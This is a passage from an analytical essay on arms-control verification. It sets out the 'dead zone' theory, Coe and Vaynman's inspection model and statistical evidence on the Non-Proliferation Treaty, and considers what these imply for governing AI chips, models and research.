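| | Few uses | Many uses |
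|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Best prospects for agreement | 16 cases, including warships. Agreements with few or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Agreements possible with close inspection or a narrow scope | 5 cases, including drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology. Almost no agreements |

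Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone" because solving one problem makes the other worse. If a civilian drone factory looks like a military one, inspectors have to examine it closely. But armies use drones for many purposes, so a close look reveals how many the country could build in wartime and which factories an enemy should bomb. Competitors could learn trade secrets too. A government may therefore refuse the inspection even if it is obeying the agreement.

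Nuclear plants are also hard to classify by purpose, but they are isolated from most other military and industrial work. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal their nuclear technology, but an inspector in a reactor would learn little about the West German army. The officials accepted inspections partly to show the Soviet Union that West Germany was not building a bomb.

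The United States and the Soviet Union held three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989, and all of them failed. Soviet negotiators wanted to include the American Space Shuttle, since a craft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also damage it. The Americans feared that inspections would expose sensitive equipment. Hostility between the two governments cannot fully explain the failure, because they signed missile treaties in 1979 and 1987.

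The theory's ratings rest on judgement, and only five cases fall in the dead zone. One of them, biotechnology, has a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe count it as support for the theory because nobody can verify compliance, but a theory that treats both a missing treaty and a weak one as confirmation is hard to refute. They also left out components and manufacturing methods, so their data cannot show whether governments could control AI chips. Their forecast that military AI will fall in the dead zone is an extrapolation.

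A technology can also leave the dead zone or avoid it. In 1964 the superpowers could not agree to freeze their missile forces, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s missiles were in underground silos, space rockets had become larger, and the Americans had stopped demanding inspections. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a proposal by Hickey, based on the 1987 missile treaty, to make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart. Scher suggests limiting computer code to 5% of a permitted model's training data and requiring the model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. Inspectors could measure both, but they would need access to data that companies guard closely.

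For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe recommend rules on behaviour, which outsiders can observe, instead of limits on possession. They accept that other governments could then respond only after the damage was done. That might be tolerable for a drone attack but not for the release of a pathogen that could kill millions. Scharre and Lamberth's history is another reason for caution, because the rules on submarines and bombing were also rules on behaviour. Rules against any use of a weapon, such as the 1925 ban on gas warfare, have a better record than rules that allow its use against only some targets.

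### How much inspection a government can accept

Both sides in an arms race could save money by agreeing to stop. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that governments seldom do so because the inspections needed to prove compliance may also reveal, for example, weak defences, troop positions or officials who might join a coup. They reject the simpler explanation that rivals would cheat in secret, because a government can prove that it is not cheating by letting inspectors see enough.

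Their mathematical model has one government that might build a weapon and another that watches it. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the first government has no reason to cheat if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects it. *S* is the largest reward the agreement can offer for compliance. A side that cheats loses this reward if inspectors catch it, or if it succeeds and the weapon becomes known. *G* is the gain from having the weapon, compared with being caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of the programme.

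Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 50 and *k* is 1. If a secret programme has a 10% chance of succeeding in a year, inspectors need at least a 33% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, they need about 88%. A published design can therefore make an agreement harder to sustain, even if it reveals nothing about what any government is doing, because it gives inspectors less time to detect a secret programme.

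In the model, openness also has an upper limit, beyond which the watching government learns so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. Suppose inspections cross that limit when they catch more than 60% of cheating. An agreement is then possible for the slower programme, which requires a 33% detection rate, but not for the faster one, which requires 88%. Better equipment helps only if it lets inspectors detect more cheating without learning more secrets.

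Coe and Vaynman's example of Iraq shows how serious the problem can be. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and this contributed to the invasion of 2003. Their suspicion had some basis, because Iraq had deceived inspectors before and planned to restart its programmes after sanctions ended.

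Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in the years between the world wars, when France wanted inspections of armaments and Britain feared that these would reveal its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement limited large warships, which spies could count. Together with the Cold War, these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off is therefore important, but it was not the only cause of those arms races. Domestic politics or a hope of winning the race could also have prevented agreement, and Coe and Vaynman chose the cases for their variety.

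Their theory helps to explain why nuclear inspectors concentrate on material. The plants that make it are few, large and slow, so inspectors can monitor it by visiting a limited number of sites. Turning the material into a bomb is a small job that a government could do at any of many military bases and disguise as work on ordinary explosives. A ban that relied on monitoring this second stage would require much more intrusive inspections. Published bomb designs mainly affect this stage, which inspectors were never well placed to monitor.

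Publication might make inspection easier in one respect, because a company has less reason to hide a production line if everyone already knows the method. But it doesn't make it easier to inspect a military base, or an AI company whose newest methods are unpublished, because there are still secrets to protect.

Inspectors could count AI chips much as they count nuclear material, but radiation detectors at borders cannot find chips because they are not radioactive, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on eight dimensions and rates AI as harder to control on most of them. The ratings are one author's opinion, and the same dimension may not matter equally for a chatbot and a project to build superintelligence.

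*The Manhattan Trap* makes that distinction. It accepts that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but argues that an agreement on superintelligence could work with imperfect inspections because a race to build it would be self-defeating. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, *G* would be small or negative, so little monitoring would be needed to remove the temptation to cheat. The argument fails if a government believes that it, but not its rival, can control superintelligence.

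### Whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty made a difference

No country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its safeguards, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*. North Korea tested its first bomb after leaving the treaty, although it had produced plutonium as a member. This record does not prove that the treaty works, because governments that did not want a bomb could join without giving up much, and those that wanted one could stay out.

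Of 13 statistical studies of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty published before 2016, six found that members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no clear relationship. In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate the treaty's effect from existing differences between the countries that joined and those that didn't.

*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) first used what was known about each country to estimate how likely it was to ratify the treaty in each year. It then matched members with non-members that had looked about equally likely to join. If two countries had similar reasons to join and only one did, a later difference between them is better evidence of the treaty's effect than a difference between all members and all non-members.

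For countries at high risk of seeking the bomb, the estimated chance of pursuing one in a given year was 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it. At those rates, about half of such countries outside the treaty would start a programme within ten years, compared with about 11% of members.

The main criticism of matching is that it works only on characteristics that researchers can observe. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes three kinds of member: states that never wanted a bomb, states that wanted one but joined under pressure and were then constrained, and states that joined under one leader and had a later leader who regretted it. All three have reason to look as if they never wanted a bomb, so no data set can reliably separate them. Programmes are also secret and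 few, so discovering a new one, or changing the starting date of a known one, can change the results.

CSIS still considers the study the most credible statistical answer so far. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that only a quite large hidden difference between members and non-members would reverse their conclusion. The treaty therefore probably restrained some governments, but the figures of 6.65% and 1.14% are less certain than their decimal places make them look.

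The treaty could have this kind of effect even if it could not stop determined cheats by itself. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* points out that neither the treaty nor the IAEA can enforce the rules. Inspectors can raise the chance that cheating is discovered, and other governments then decide how to respond.

### Three explanations of the table

The cases may differ because control works where builders still need something scarce. This fits the contrast between nuclear weapons, which require material from large plants, and printed guns, which require little more than a printer and ammunition. Centrifuges fall in between because suppliers can delay a country but may not be able to stop it from making its own parts.

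Chokepoints explain the chemical weapons case badly. Russia and the United States had everything they needed to make these weapons, yet they destroyed their declared stocks. A chokepoint limits what unwilling governments and individuals can do, but it cannot explain why a government gives up weapons it already has.

Chokepoints can also depend on one another. Scher notes that a forbidden project to automate AI research would usually need both unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable model. If a developer publishes the weights of such a model, only the chips remain scarce. A policy on open-weight models that is made separately from the policy on AI research could therefore remove a control that the latter relies on.

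The weapon's usefulness better explains why both countries destroyed their chemical stockpiles, since they lost little by giving up gas. This explanation also fits drones, which armies at war would not give up. It is also consistent with the absence of limits on AI research, from which governments expect great economic and military benefits.

Nuclear weapons fit this explanation worst. They are the most powerful weapons, yet the great majority of governments do without them. Usefulness explains why established nuclear powers keep their bombs, and only South Africa has dismantled an arsenal it built itself. But explaining why other countries never acquired any also requires considering the difficulty of making fissile material, protection by allies, the threat of sanctions and probably the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A bomb may also be worth less to Italy, which has American protection, than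 to North Korea, which fears an American attack. Usefulness therefore has to be judged separately for each government, which makes it harder to measure and easier to adjust afterwards to fit what the government did.

The third explanation is the number of actors able to build the technology. The earlier formula shows why at least one success becomes more likely as that number grows, and Scharre and Lamberth found that agreements are easier when fewer countries have to take part. The missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union had complicated rules but only two parties. Printed guns are at the other extreme, because millions of people own a printer and no negotiator can speak for them.

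Pathogens are hard to classify because many people can read a genome, but the number who could turn one into a weapon is unknown. In the trial with 153 novices, most failed at the individual laboratory tasks, so counting everyone who can read a genome would greatly overstate how many could make a weapon.

Advanced AI research fits this explanation worst. Only a few companies train the leading models or make the necessary chips. If having few producers were enough to make control work, governments should have found AI easier to limit than drones or guns. Instead, the United States and China have agreed only to talk, because each sees a large advantage in staying ahead and neither can yet verify what the other is training.
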